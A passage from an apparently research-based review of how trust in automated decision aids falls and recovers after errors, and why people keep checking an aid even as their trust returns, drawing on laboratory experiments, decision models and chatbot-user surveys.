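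Participants' trust in the advice rose, fell and recovered in the usual way, and their behaviour towards it and estimates of its reliability followed the same course. Overall, they trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, but how readily they forgave errors did not differ between the three. There was no sign that trust in the AI fell more steeply or recovered more slowly than trust in the expert.

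In an earlier online experiment by the same group, 281 people assessed loan applications with the help of ten recommendations. For some participants all ten were correct, while for the others the seventh was obviously wrong. Trust averaged 81.5 out of 100 without the error and 77.7 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .053). In two similar online experiments, also by this group, with X-ray images and with containers at a chemical plant, the failure reduced trust significantly. The loss of trust did not detectably depend on whether the adviser was an experienced colleague, an AI or a conventional decision support system.

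The drop of about 4 points in the loan task probably understates the immediate reaction. Participants rated their trust only once, after the tenth recommendation, when three correct recommendations had followed the mistake. The researchers also excluded anyone who had followed the obviously wrong advice exactly, because they could not tell whether these people had trusted the adviser too much or had not paid attention. If the findings of Yang and colleagues apply here, people misled by the bad advice would have lost more trust than those who resisted it.

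### When trust does not come back

In all these studies, trust recovered or seemed to be recovering. But experiments at Dalhousie University show that a long run of correct advice is not always enough to restore trust. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with the colours in a 51 to 49 ratio. An automated aid made a recommendation on each of 300 trials, and participants rated their trust in it every ten trials. For one group, the aid was right 50% of the time in the first block of 50 trials and improved by ten percentage points per block until it was always right. For the other group, its reliability fell from 100% to 50% in the same steps.

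According to the laboratory's own account, trust fell through all 300 trials in the group whose aid improved, even after the aid had stopped making mistakes. The researchers had expected trust to grow in this group. Trust also fell in the group whose aid was getting worse.

The decline in the first half is easier to explain. In the group with the improving aid, 60 of the first 150 recommendations were wrong, and in all three of those blocks the aid's reliability was below the 72% to 76% at which gains and losses balanced in the recognition task. But in the second half only 15 of 150 recommendations were wrong, so trust should have risen.

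The researchers offer two explanations. People who learn early on that an aid is poor may stop considering its recommendations, and so stop noticing how good they are. Participants were also not told which answers were correct, so anyone who had stopped assessing the aid could not find out that it had improved. Lee and See describe a similar problem with aids that people stop using, but here the recommendation still appeared on every trial. In a follow-up experiment, the aid started at 70% and improved to 100%. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off, so an improving aid can gain trust if it starts at a tolerable level.

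The continuous decline did not appear again when the laboratory changed the procedure. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people to give their own answer before they saw the aid's recommendation. Among the 80 participants analyzed, trust stayed about the same whether the aid improved or deteriorated, and it did not differ between the groups, but their use of the advice followed its reliability. Holland and colleagues suggest that answering first may have changed how people saw the advice in relation to their own performance.

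A lack of immediate feedback cannot fully explain why people fail to regain trust when an aid improves. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 participants the correct answer after every trial, but trust again stayed flat as reliability changed. People who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who had started with the 50% reliable aid. Feedback may still have prevented the decline in trust found in the laboratory's first experiment.

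By the end of the session, both groups had seen 225 correct recommendations out of 300, but their trust ratings still differed. The ratings would have matched if trust depended only on the number of successes and failures. First impressions seem to have set a level of trust that later evidence hardly changed.

However, the difference between the groups is less certain than it looks, because the analysis apparently counted repeated measurements of the same person as separate evidence. Holland and Neyedli report the difference as F(1,452). The second number should reflect how many independent people are compared, so with 80 participants it should be about 78, as it was in the 2024 experiment.

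In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee call a process contingent if small disturbances lead to different endpoints, and convergent if different starting points lead to the same endpoint. Lee and Moray's equation describes a convergent process, since any two people who see the same performance for long enough will end up with the same trust. The Dalhousie feedback experiment looks more contingent, at least over 300 trials. Renata and Lee also note that most studies in this field last only hours or days, so these studies cannot distinguish a lasting difference from a slow recovery.

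### What helps or hinders recovery

The number of failures seems to matter most. Trust recovered in the Berlin study after one failure among many successes, and Lee and Moray's equation predicts recovery after a fault that lasts one trial. The improving Dalhousie aid, by contrast, was wrong in 25 of its first 50 recommendations, no better than a coin toss, so a participant could reasonably ignore it at that point.

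The Berlin experiment shows that an early failure does not by itself prevent trust from recovering. But the students there had some practice with the aid and knew that it was reliable though imperfect. Rieger and colleagues' participants received perfect advice for a period before the errors began. Good experience or credible information beforehand may help people treat a failure as an exception. The Dalhousie participants had neither when they started using the 50% aid. Because that aid's errors were both early and numerous, those experiments cannot separate the effects of timing and number.

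Greater danger may also lower the level to which trust can return. Raeth and Reising assumed this when they adapted Lee and Moray's equation to combat pilots. They based the assumption partly on Victor Riley, who had found in earlier experiments that people relied less on unreliable automation when errors could have more severe consequences. They tested it only by running the equation through imaginary missions, so it remains a conjecture.

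Participants at the pasteurisation plant regained trust without an explanation, so one is evidently not necessary, though it might speed recovery. Designers can have an aid apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better, and researchers call these measures trust repair. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (Pak and Rovira, 2023) starts from the mixed results these measures have had.

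Researchers cannot tell whether an apology works from a rating taken straight after it, because trust might have returned just as far after a few more correct recommendations. They would have to follow ratings over a run of trials in groups with and without the apology. In the recognition task, even an apology that restored all the trust lost through one failure would have shortened the recovery by only about three correct recommendations. If an aid gives advice every minute, the user might hardly notice the benefit, but if it gives advice once a month, the same apology could spare them about three months of doubt.

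## What determines how much an operator checks

How much an operator checks an automated aid depends on how much time checking takes from other tasks and what it might prevent, as well as on how reliable the operator thinks the aid is. An operator who doubts the aid may still confirm its diagnosis without opening the readings when other tasks are pressing. If a mistake would be serious, even an operator who trusts the aid highly may open every reading.

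### How much monitoring is enough

Neville Moray (one of the two researchers behind the pump experiment) and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that it can be rational to look at a reliable aid only rarely. An operator can look at only one display at a time, so each look at an aid that almost never fails takes attention from displays more likely to show something new. Even an operator who divides attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the aid fails, so missing a failure doesn't prove that the operator was monitoring too little. *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

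Moray and Inagaki use the word "eutactic" for the right amount of monitoring. An operator who looks less often than that is complacent, and one who looks more often is sceptical. Researchers must work out the right amount before they can apply these labels.

The engineer John Senders, who studied how people watch several dials at once, estimated how often an operator needs to look at a dial from how fast its reading changes. He used a theorem from communications engineering, which says that an observer can reconstruct a varying signal by sampling it at twice its highest frequency. If a tank level never completes more than one rise and fall in 100 seconds, a look every 50 seconds is enough. A level that varies ten times as fast needs a look every 5 seconds. Senders found that trained observers roughly followed this pattern, although they looked at slow dials more often than necessary and at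 fast dials less often than the theorem requires.

Parasuraman and Manzey object that sampling models of this kind leave out how important a reading is and how much effort it takes to check. Cabin pressure and humidity might vary equally fast, but a missed drop in pressure could kill the crew. Two readings may also be equally informative even though one is always visible and the other takes several clicks to open.

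The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues included these factors in SEEV, a model of where people look. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value:

chance of looking at a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value

In the SEEV model, salience, effort, expectancy and value each have their own weight. In the spacecraft task, the red alarm is salient, while checking a flow meter takes effort because the operator has to click on it. Expectancy is how likely the operator thinks it is that a display will show something new, and value is how much that information matters. Someone who thinks the aid is always right expects the flow meter to show nothing new and has less reason to open it. SEEV's benchmark for good monitoring includes only expectancy and value, because a display's brightness doesn't affect how important it is. But when checking a display takes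 time away from other work, the benchmark should account for that time too.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That result is hard to reconcile with the argument that a reliable aid should be checked less often. The right amount of monitoring and the number of people classed as complacent evidently both depend on which penalties a model includes.

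### When a check is worth its cost

The choice is simpler when an aid gives a single recommendation and the operator has to decide whether to test it. Let p be the operator's estimate of the chance that the aid is wrong, L the loss from following wrong advice, and C the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check that always catches the error at no further expense, the only cost is C. So the operator should check when:

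p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

If testing a diagnosis on the spacecraft takes 12 seconds, and confirming a wrong one adds four minutes of manual control, a check is worthwhile when the operator thinks more than one diagnosis in 20 is wrong (12 ÷ 240). If a wrong repair added four hours, the threshold would fall to about one in 1,200, and it would make sense to check even an excellent aid.

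Real checks can miss errors, and catching an error doesn't make it free. An operator who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the true fault. If a check catches a share s of errors and each caught error costs R to put right, the rule becomes:

p × s × (L − R) > C

In the same example, with s at 90% and R at one minute, the threshold rises from 5% to about 7%. Checking is less worthwhile when it is less effective or when a caught error still takes a lot of time to deal with.

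In this rule, trust is related only to the estimate p. A single failure can push p over the threshold, but checking can also change because a mistake has become more serious or a reading easier to open. Students in the Berlin experiments received a fixed sum for completing the study, so following a wrong diagnosis apparently cost them no money. For these students, L consisted of extra work, embarrassment and having disobeyed the instruction to check.

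People do not always follow the rule, even when checking takes little effort. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended an action. The aid gave a wrong recommendation on 6 of 100 events. These students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always accurate.

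Afterwards, the students estimated that the aid's recommendations had been right about 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%). If they thought it was wrong almost one time in five, and could test it by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, they should have checked it nearly every time. Yet on average they followed 3.9 of the 6 wrong recommendations, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

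This doesn't show how much participants checked, because someone could look at a gauge and still obey the aid. They also gave their estimates at the end, and might have thought more highly of the aid while using it. But the result suggests that a low opinion of an aid is not enough to make people check it. The tracking task ran continuously, so even a glance at a gauge took attention away from it, and a mistake had no serious consequences.

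Relying on the aid also helped. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Moray and Inagaki could point out that the students gained more than they lost by relying on the aid. A safety engineer might reply that in a real cockpit, one missed event could outweigh many correct responses.

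### How long a check should last

The cost-and-loss rule treats a check as something an operator either does or skips. But a person reading a long draft also has to decide when to stop. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model of that decision for people who check work produced by AI. It makes five assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it.
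- A repaired draft is sound.
- The checker wants to minimise total expected minutes, including the time that an undetected error will cost later, and relies on a believed error rate q.
- The checker decides in advance how long to check and doesn't stop at the first error.

Because of the second assumption, each further minute of checking is less likely to find an error than the one before. A minute is still worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. If an undetected error costs c minutes later and a detected one takes R minutes to repair, the two sides balance when:

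q × (c − R) ÷ κ × e^(−V/κ) = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

If q is below the threshold q†, the best amount of time to spend checking is zero. The threshold is the cost of finding an error divided by the loss that finding it prevents, which is another form of the cost-and-loss rule.

In Lijo's main example, finding an error takes an average of 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and the loss from an undetected error is 600 minutes. The threshold is then about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to several error rates, assuming the checker's belief is correct.

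| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time | Drafts that still contain an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Each halving of the error rate cuts checking time by about three and a half minutes, until the rate nears the threshold below which drafts are left unchecked. Above that threshold, the share of drafts that still contain an error after checking stays constant, because the checker uses every improvement in the drafts to save time. The final work becomes more accurate only when the error rate falls below the threshold.

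The model also estimates how much time a checker loses by misjudging the aid's error rate. A checker who believes the rate is 2% when it is actually 20% saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are discovered. A checker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes. Someone unsure how far to trust an aid after a failure would therefore lose less time by being too cautious than by trusting it too much, at least with the time losses assumed here.

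A short run of successes gives little reason to stop checking. Lijo calculates that a checker would need 352 correct drafts in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. By the same formula, the failure-free group in Berlin, which saw 20 correct diagnoses, could rule out only error rates above about 14%. The researchers had told these students that the aid was highly reliable, but its record in the session could not have shown that a full check was unnecessary.

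The best checking time follows the logarithm of the error rate under the assumed shape of the search, but not under the other shapes Lijo tried. If the checker stops at the first error found, the share of drafts that still contain an error after checking is not quite constant either, and falls from 0.84% to 0.60% as the drafts' original error rate rises from 2% to 30%. For any shape of search, people who overestimate an aid's reliability will check no more than they should, and will let through at least as many errors as they would if they checked as much as they should.

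Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up one at a time in company filings. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and an undetected error wasted 10 hours. Looking up all nine figures therefore saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

When Lijo told the reviewing model the true error rate, the model checked more as the rate rose. On average, the number of lookups increased with the logarithm of the error rate, but in 96% of reviews the model looked up either none or all nine of the figures. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of the reviews, while at 10% and above it always looked up all nine. A smooth average can therefore come from reviewers who each switch between checking everything and checking nothing. Partial checks would have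 been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the errors.

In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it was given the true rate, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. This supports the prediction that misplaced confidence makes work faster and worse. But the reviewer's instructions gave explicit prices, so it could calculate how much to check. An operator has to guess those values, gets tired and forms habits, so the experiment doesn't show that people set their checking this way.

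### What people stop checking first

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows which checks people drop when an aid keeps being right. Of 56 engineering students, 14 ran the spacecraft simulation by hand throughout, and the rest were split evenly among three aids. The first aid only named the fault. The second also listed the repair steps for the student to carry out. The third, the most automated, did the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers used this third aid again in the experiment with the early failure. The students used their aids for three 40-minute blocks and received six correct diagnoses in each block.

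Over these blocks, the students opened fewer of the readings useful for testing a diagnosis (F(2,78) = 9.43, p < .01). But they still completed an average of 93.5% of the strictly necessary steps, which included opening certain readings, and this share did not change significantly from block to block. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as optimisation, meaning that the students had learned which readings they needed and stopped spending time on the others.

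This fits the cost-and-loss rule, since a reading that adds nothing to a check isn't worth opening, no matter how little the operator trusts the aid. Growing trust might also have made the students less thorough, so that they dropped the least important readings first. The researchers did not ask the students how much they trusted the aid, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Students also completed a smaller share of the necessary checking steps when a fault took more effort to verify (F(2,78) = 7.50, p < .01).

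| Difficulty of the check | Necessary steps | Share completed | Average frequency of a skipped step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 readings | 97.6% | One in about 21 faults |
| Medium | 3 or 4 readings | 93.1% | One in 4 or 5 faults |
| High | 2 readings and 2 control actions | 91.1% | One in about 3 faults |

The students were more likely to skip any given step when the whole check was more demanding. Longer checks offer more opportunities to skip a step, but this alone would not have lowered the percentage of steps completed.

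For the hardest faults, students with the most automated aid completed significantly fewer checking steps than the others. Most of them opened the necessary readings but skipped the most time-consuming part of the check, the control actions, which required them to intervene in the system and watch its response. All three aids gave the same correct diagnoses, so a difference in reliability cannot explain why this group checked less.

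The effort of checking does not fully explain the difference either, because all three groups could use the same control actions. Manzey and colleagues point out that students with the most automated aid never had to carry out control actions during a repair, and suggest that these students carried the habit over into checking. Because a single click completed the repair, stopping for a manual test may also have seemed like a bigger interruption. These students took about 21 seconds to identify a fault, compared with 28 seconds in the other two groups.

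#### What the score for necessary steps leaves out

Manzey and colleagues chose the necessary steps through a task analysis, which they describe as a model of eutactic sampling. The analysis identifies what an operator must look at to be certain of a diagnosis, but it does not weigh the time this takes against the risk of an error. A score of 100% therefore means a complete check, which the risk does not always justify. By the cost-and-loss rule, an operator with a very reliable aid and little at stake might be right to skip some steps. The students had clear instructions to check every diagnosis, so a complete check was a reasonable standard for them.

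The score ignores any readings beyond the necessary ones, so it can show when an operator who checks as much as needed (eutactic) starts checking too little (complacent), but not when an operator who checks too much (sceptical) cuts back to what is needed.

The extra readings can still help, because an operator who has misread a flow meter might notice the mistake when a history graph doesn't match. The necessary steps are enough for someone who reads every display correctly, but up to half of the students with an aid in this experiment followed a wrong diagnosis when one finally came, including some who had opened everything they needed. Operators can therefore lose real protection against mistakes even when their score for necessary steps stays stable.

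### Accountability and lack of sleep

People may also check more for reasons unrelated to the aid's performance. Having to answer for a mistake makes its consequences worse for the operator, which raises L in the cost-and-loss rule without changing the estimate of the aid's reliability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested the effect of accountability on students in a simulated flight task like the one in Skitka's NASA report. Students made fewer errors with the aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

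Results from professional pilots are less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights. Making some of them accountable for how they used the automation had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, regardless of which group they were in. A 1996 abstract, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, similarly links felt accountability to more verification and fewer errors among both students and pilots. It probably describes early results from the same two projects, so it adds little independent evidence.

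The pilots' feelings of accountability were not randomly assigned. Conscientious pilots may feel more responsible and also check more, without one causing the other. The experiment with students is better evidence that accountability has an effect. Professional pilots may already have felt responsible enough that a further instruction made little difference.

Students in an experiment by the Berlin group checked the aid more when they were short of sleep, although leaving more to it would have saved effort. The group had not expected this result. The 32 engineering students ran the spacecraft simulation once during the day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake, and half did the night session first. They opened 97% of the necessary readings at night and 92% during the day (F(1,30) = 4.34, p < .05). They also took longer to decide at night, 22.7 seconds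 compared with 19.6.

The researchers suggest that the students knew they were more likely to make mistakes at night and compensated by being careful. Checking may also have helped them stay awake. The extra care led them to rate the work as more effortful and respond more slowly to the communication icon, but it also made them less likely to follow the aid when it finally gave a wrong diagnosis. Seven of 16 students followed it during the day, compared with 1 of 16 at night.

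The researchers did not measure trust, so the tired students may also have trusted the aid less. Any such loss of trust would not have come from the aid's performance, because every diagnosis before the last was correct. The night session raised checking by about five percentage points, roughly the difference between the early-failure and failure-free groups in the experiment where trust recovered. A high checking score alone therefore cannot show that an operator doubts the aid or remembers a failure.

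## Why trust can recover while checking stays high

The Berlin experiment gives some evidence that operators do not relax their checking as trust returns after a failure. Other researchers have compared trust and behaviour across people and found, on average, only a weak connection. These findings are some evidence against the simplest account of checking, which is that people check what they distrust. If that were right, people who trust an aid more would check it less, and checking would fall as trust recovered.

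### How closely trust and behaviour are related

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 published correlations between people's trust in an aid and their reliance on it, meaning how often they used it or did what it recommended. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% (0.15 squared) of the differences between people in reliance.

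The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from only six people. In Lee and Moray's pump experiment, participants who trusted the automation more used it slightly less. The average may be a little too high, because one study reported the value of a significant correlation but not of a non-significant one.

Patton and Wickens (2024) call the average correlation "quite low" in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, a later version of the same review. They also found that in experiments that varied an aid's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

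Fewer correlations between trust and checking are available. Patton found three that used eye movements, from two studies with 35 and 6 participants. They averaged −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more looked at it less. In another study, 45 people could click to see more information before they accepted or rejected the aid's advice, and those who trusted the aid more clicked more (0.35). Including that study brings the average to −0.14, but Patton also gives the average without it, on the grounds that a click takes more effort than a glance. The Berlin group also measured checking by clicks, so the study with the positive correlation is the one most like theirs.

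In *Verification Without Distrust*, 153 chatbot users, most of them frequent, rated the statements "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". About two-thirds agreed that they double-check, while 37% agreed that they trust the answers. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17).

That result depends partly on five people who gave the same response to every item. When the researcher left them out, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The survey is therefore evidence against a strong tendency for trusting users to check less, but a modest tendency remains possible. The survey also relied on people's own reports of how often they check, which they may overstate because they like to think of themselves as careful.

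In one fact-checking experiment, people who trusted an AI system more did report checking it less, as expected. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people each assess eight claims with help from a system that was wrong about half of them. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict. Those with more trust in the system followed its verdicts more often (0.425) and reported using the documents less often (−0.29). Trust accounted for about 8% of the differences in reported document use.

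The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and following the verdicts in each of its three groups. These can hardly be right if the overall correlation is clearly positive and the groups had similar levels of trust and followed the verdicts about equally often. They may actually be the correlations between trust and using the documents.

Low trust also went with frequent checking in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), which grouped users of an automated threat detector by how their trust changed. One group, the "disbelievers", usually scanned the four photos themselves before deciding. They ended with the lowest trust in the detector and the highest confidence in themselves.

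In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 army aviators manage four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used it. They switched it on more often for tracking a target and managing resources than for the other two tasks, and accepted prompts to use it more often when their workload was high. With only 17 people, though, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust.

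Imprecise measures make any correlation look weaker than it is. The usual correction is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the trust measure × consistency of the behaviour measure)

A consistency of 1 means a measure contains no random error. If both measures had a consistency of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.25. Trust would then account for about 6% of the differences in reliance instead of 2%, which is still a small share.

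Correlations across people also cannot show what happens when one person's trust changes. A conscientious operator may trust an aid highly and still check everything, while a careless colleague may distrust it and check nothing, yet both might check more than usual after a failure. The weak correlations make it less surprising that trust and checking can diverge, but they don't explain why checking stays high after a particular failure.

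A randomized experiment by Warren and colleagues gives stronger evidence that something other than trust can change how much people check. Some participants received a written explanation of each verdict, while others received only the verdict and a certainty score. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% or 57% of those with one, depending on the type of explanation. Yet the researchers found no difference in trust between the groups. People apparently opened fewer documents because they had already learned some of what they wanted to know from the explanation.

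### A gradual rating and a yes-or-no decision

Trust can rise gradually, but an operator either checks a reading or does not. Under the cost-and-loss rule, the operator checks when the estimated chance of an error is above a threshold. Trust can therefore change considerably without affecting checking, as long as that estimate stays on the same side of the threshold.

Trust ratings may also be too coarse to show differences that matter for checking. Someone might give nine out of ten both to an aid that is right 98% of the time and to one that is right 96% of the time. But the second aid is wrong twice as often, so skipping checks lets through twice as many errors on average.

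*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) presents a model that combines gradual and sudden change. Decision field theory treats a choice as a preference that drifts until it reaches a threshold. The paper extends this to operators who choose repeatedly between automatic and manual control. The model covers using automation, not checking it, but the same reasoning could apply to checks.

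#### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a hypothetical operator expects one output in 50 to be wrong, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen one failure in 50 outputs. A check takes 9 seconds, and following a wrong output wastes 500 seconds. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the estimated chance of a failure is above 1.8% (9 ÷ 500).

The operator finds out whether each new output was right and adds it to the tally. If n is the number of new outputs so far, including any failure, the estimated chance that the next output is wrong is:

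with no failure: 1 ÷ (50 + n)

with a failure on the first output: 2 ÷ (50 + n)

| New outputs so far | Estimate with no failure | Check the next one? | Estimate after an initial failure | Check the next one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | Yes | 2.00% | Yes |
| 1 | 1.96% | Yes | 3.92% | Yes |
| 6 | 1.79% | No | 3.57% | Yes |
| 20 | 1.43% | No | 2.86% | Yes |
| 50 | 1.00% | No | 2.00% | Yes |
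| 62 | 0.89% | No | 1.79% | No |

Without a failure, the operator stops checking after 6 correct outputs, when the estimate falls to 1/56. After an initial failure, the estimate takes 50 outputs to return to 2%, and the operator continues to check for another 12. If trust reflects only the estimate, it has fully recovered before those 12 outputs, but the operator still checks all of them.

This happens because the operator was already checking at the start. An estimate of 2% justified a check before anything had gone wrong, so it still does when the operator returns to it. To stop checking, the operator has to trust the aid more than at the start. The same may have been true in Berlin. Nobody has shown that students skipped checks at their starting level of trust, so there was no clear reason to expect them to skip checks when their trust returned to that level.

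#### Where the illustration fails

Trust in the Berlin experiment recovered sooner than in this example, after about 15 correct diagnoses instead of 49. A different starting belief can fix this. If the operator begins with a tally of *a* failures in *m* outputs, the estimate returns to its starting level when:

(a + 1) ÷ (m + n) = a ÷ m, which gives n = m ÷ a

The time to recovery is therefore one divided by the failure rate the operator first expected, however firm that expectation was. The early-failure group had seen 16 diagnoses, including the failure, by the time its trust returned. This would fit an initial expectation that about one diagnosis in 16 would be wrong, which is believable for students who knew only that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

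The checking results are harder to explain this way. Students who had seen no failure still opened 92% of the necessary readings. If they had expected one failure in 16 and their threshold had been a tenth below that, as in the example, they would have stopped checking after two correct diagnoses. A much lower threshold or a much firmer starting belief would have kept them checking for the whole session. But then both groups would have checked everything, whereas the early-failure group actually checked more.

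If the students had different thresholds, some would have stopped checking early and others late, and average checking in the failure-free group would have fallen gradually. The researchers found no significant decline. Almost everyone in that group also skipped some checks, which doesn't look like a few people giving up checking while the rest continued. A threshold can explain why trust might return before checking decreases, but the students' behaviour does not show the sudden stop that a threshold would produce.

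### Trust in the aid and doubt about the next answer

The Berlin students rated AFIRA as a whole, but at each alarm they had to decide whether to check a single diagnosis. A person can trust an aid overall and still doubt one of its diagnoses, just as someone who trusts their doctor may ask for a second opinion before an operation.

If this difference explains the gap between trust and checking, people should check some answers much more than others without changing their opinion of the aid. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants accepted 73% of the system's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. They accepted 63% of verdicts with a high certainty score and 47% of those with a low one. General trust in the system cannot explain these differences, because each participant judged every kind of verdict.

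When the chatbot users in *Verification Without Distrust* picked from a list the kinds of output they always verify, 68% picked facts and 52% picked numbers, but only 37% picked creative ideas. Their rating of the chatbot's answers in general could not reflect these differences.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. Its hypothesis was that the trust people report just after one decision would better predict what they do on the next. Asking close to the decision may not be enough, however. The army aviators rated their trust after every five-minute trial, and those ratings did not predict their use of the automation either. A closer match would be to ask operators, before they open any readings, how likely they think the current diagnosis is to be right.

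This explanation helps explain the weak correlations between trust and checking, but it does not fully explain why the early-failure group in the Berlin result checked more throughout the session, although both groups then received correct diagnoses from the same aid. If the students judged each diagnosis separately, the early failure must still have influenced how they judged the later ones.

### Knowing how the aid can fail

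A failure could influence later decisions by teaching the operator something that successes cannot undo. The researchers had told all the Berlin students that AFIRA was imperfect. The early-failure group had also watched it name the wrong fault, and most had presumably seen for themselves which reading revealed the mistake. Further correct diagnoses could persuade them that such mistakes were rare, but not that they never happened.

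Suppose an operator thinks there is an even chance that an aid is flawless, and that otherwise it is wrong 4% of the time. The operator's estimate of the chance that the next output is wrong starts at 2%. After 20 correct outputs it falls to about 1.2%, because a run of successes makes it more likely that the aid is flawless. A single failure shows that the aid is not flawless, so the estimate rises to 4% and stays there, no matter how many correct outputs follow.

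This would explain why checking stays high, but it makes the recovery of trust harder to explain, since the operator's estimate never improves. Trust ratings could recover only if they also reflect something else, such as how smoothly the work has been going. The students had heard that the aid could fail, so few of them should have started out thinking it was flawless. For them, the failure would have mattered mainly as a specific example of something they had been warned about only vaguely.

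If people learn how an aid fails, they should become more careful about that kind of failure and not about everything the aid does. An earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues somewhat supports this. During training on the simulated life-support task, some of their 24 participants experienced the aid missing faults, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced misses were afterwards less complacent about the aid's alarms but no less complacent about its diagnoses. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect on diagnoses, but the failures evidently did not make people more careful about everything the aid did.

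*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of error in an experiment with 68 people. The participants monitored drones with a collision-warning aid that was prone either to missing collisions or to giving false alarms, and the researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount in both cases, but behaviour changed differently. People acted on warnings more often when the aid tended to miss collisions, and were more willing to assume all was well during its silence when it tended to give false alarms.

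People have reason to give less weight to warnings from an aid that often gives false alarms, while still being reassured when it gives no warning. A single trust rating can show that people think less of an aid, but not which of its outputs they now doubt. Overall trust might therefore recover while people remain wary of one kind of output. The drone experiment involved repeated errors, though, so we can't tell from it how long such wariness would last after a single error.

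Chatbot users describe similarly specific doubts. In written answers for *Verification Without Distrust*, they most often mentioned mistakes in mathematics and invented references. Someone who has found an invented reference may look up every reference from then on but accept the chatbot's summaries without checking them.

The Berlin papers report a single checking score for all kinds of fault, so they cannot show whether the early-failure group was especially careful with diagnoses like the one that had been wrong. Breaking the score down by fault would help test this. If, after a false nitrogen diagnosis, these students checked only the nitrogen flow more thoroughly than the failure-free group did, they had probably learned about a particular weakness in the automation. If they checked everything more thoroughly, they had probably become more careful in general.

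### Routines and instructions

An operator may also check because checking is a routine part of the job. Pilots work through a checklist before every take-off, however much they trust the aircraft. People who check out of routine will probably keep checking whether their trust rises or falls, until someone changes the procedure or other work leaves them less time for it.

If the students mostly obeyed the instruction to cross-check every diagnosis, their checking would have stayed high while their trust rose. The results for both Berlin groups look much like this pattern.

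*Verification Without Distrust* also interprets checking by chatbot users as a routine, and compares it to proofreading. One user wrote that they usually trust the chatbot's responses but always check them. No experimenter had told these users to check, so people can evidently adopt such a rule on their own. But the survey questioned users only once and did not follow anyone through a failure, so we don't know whether they began checking because a chatbot had misled them or had always done so.

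Both Berlin groups received the same instruction, so the instruction alone cannot explain why one group checked more. The early failure may have made the students take the instruction more seriously, because it immediately showed them what the warning was about. It was also the first real fault they faced with the aid, and they were still working out how to handle a diagnosis. A student who settled on a strict procedure then could have kept following it two hours later without remembering the failure or feeling any distrust.

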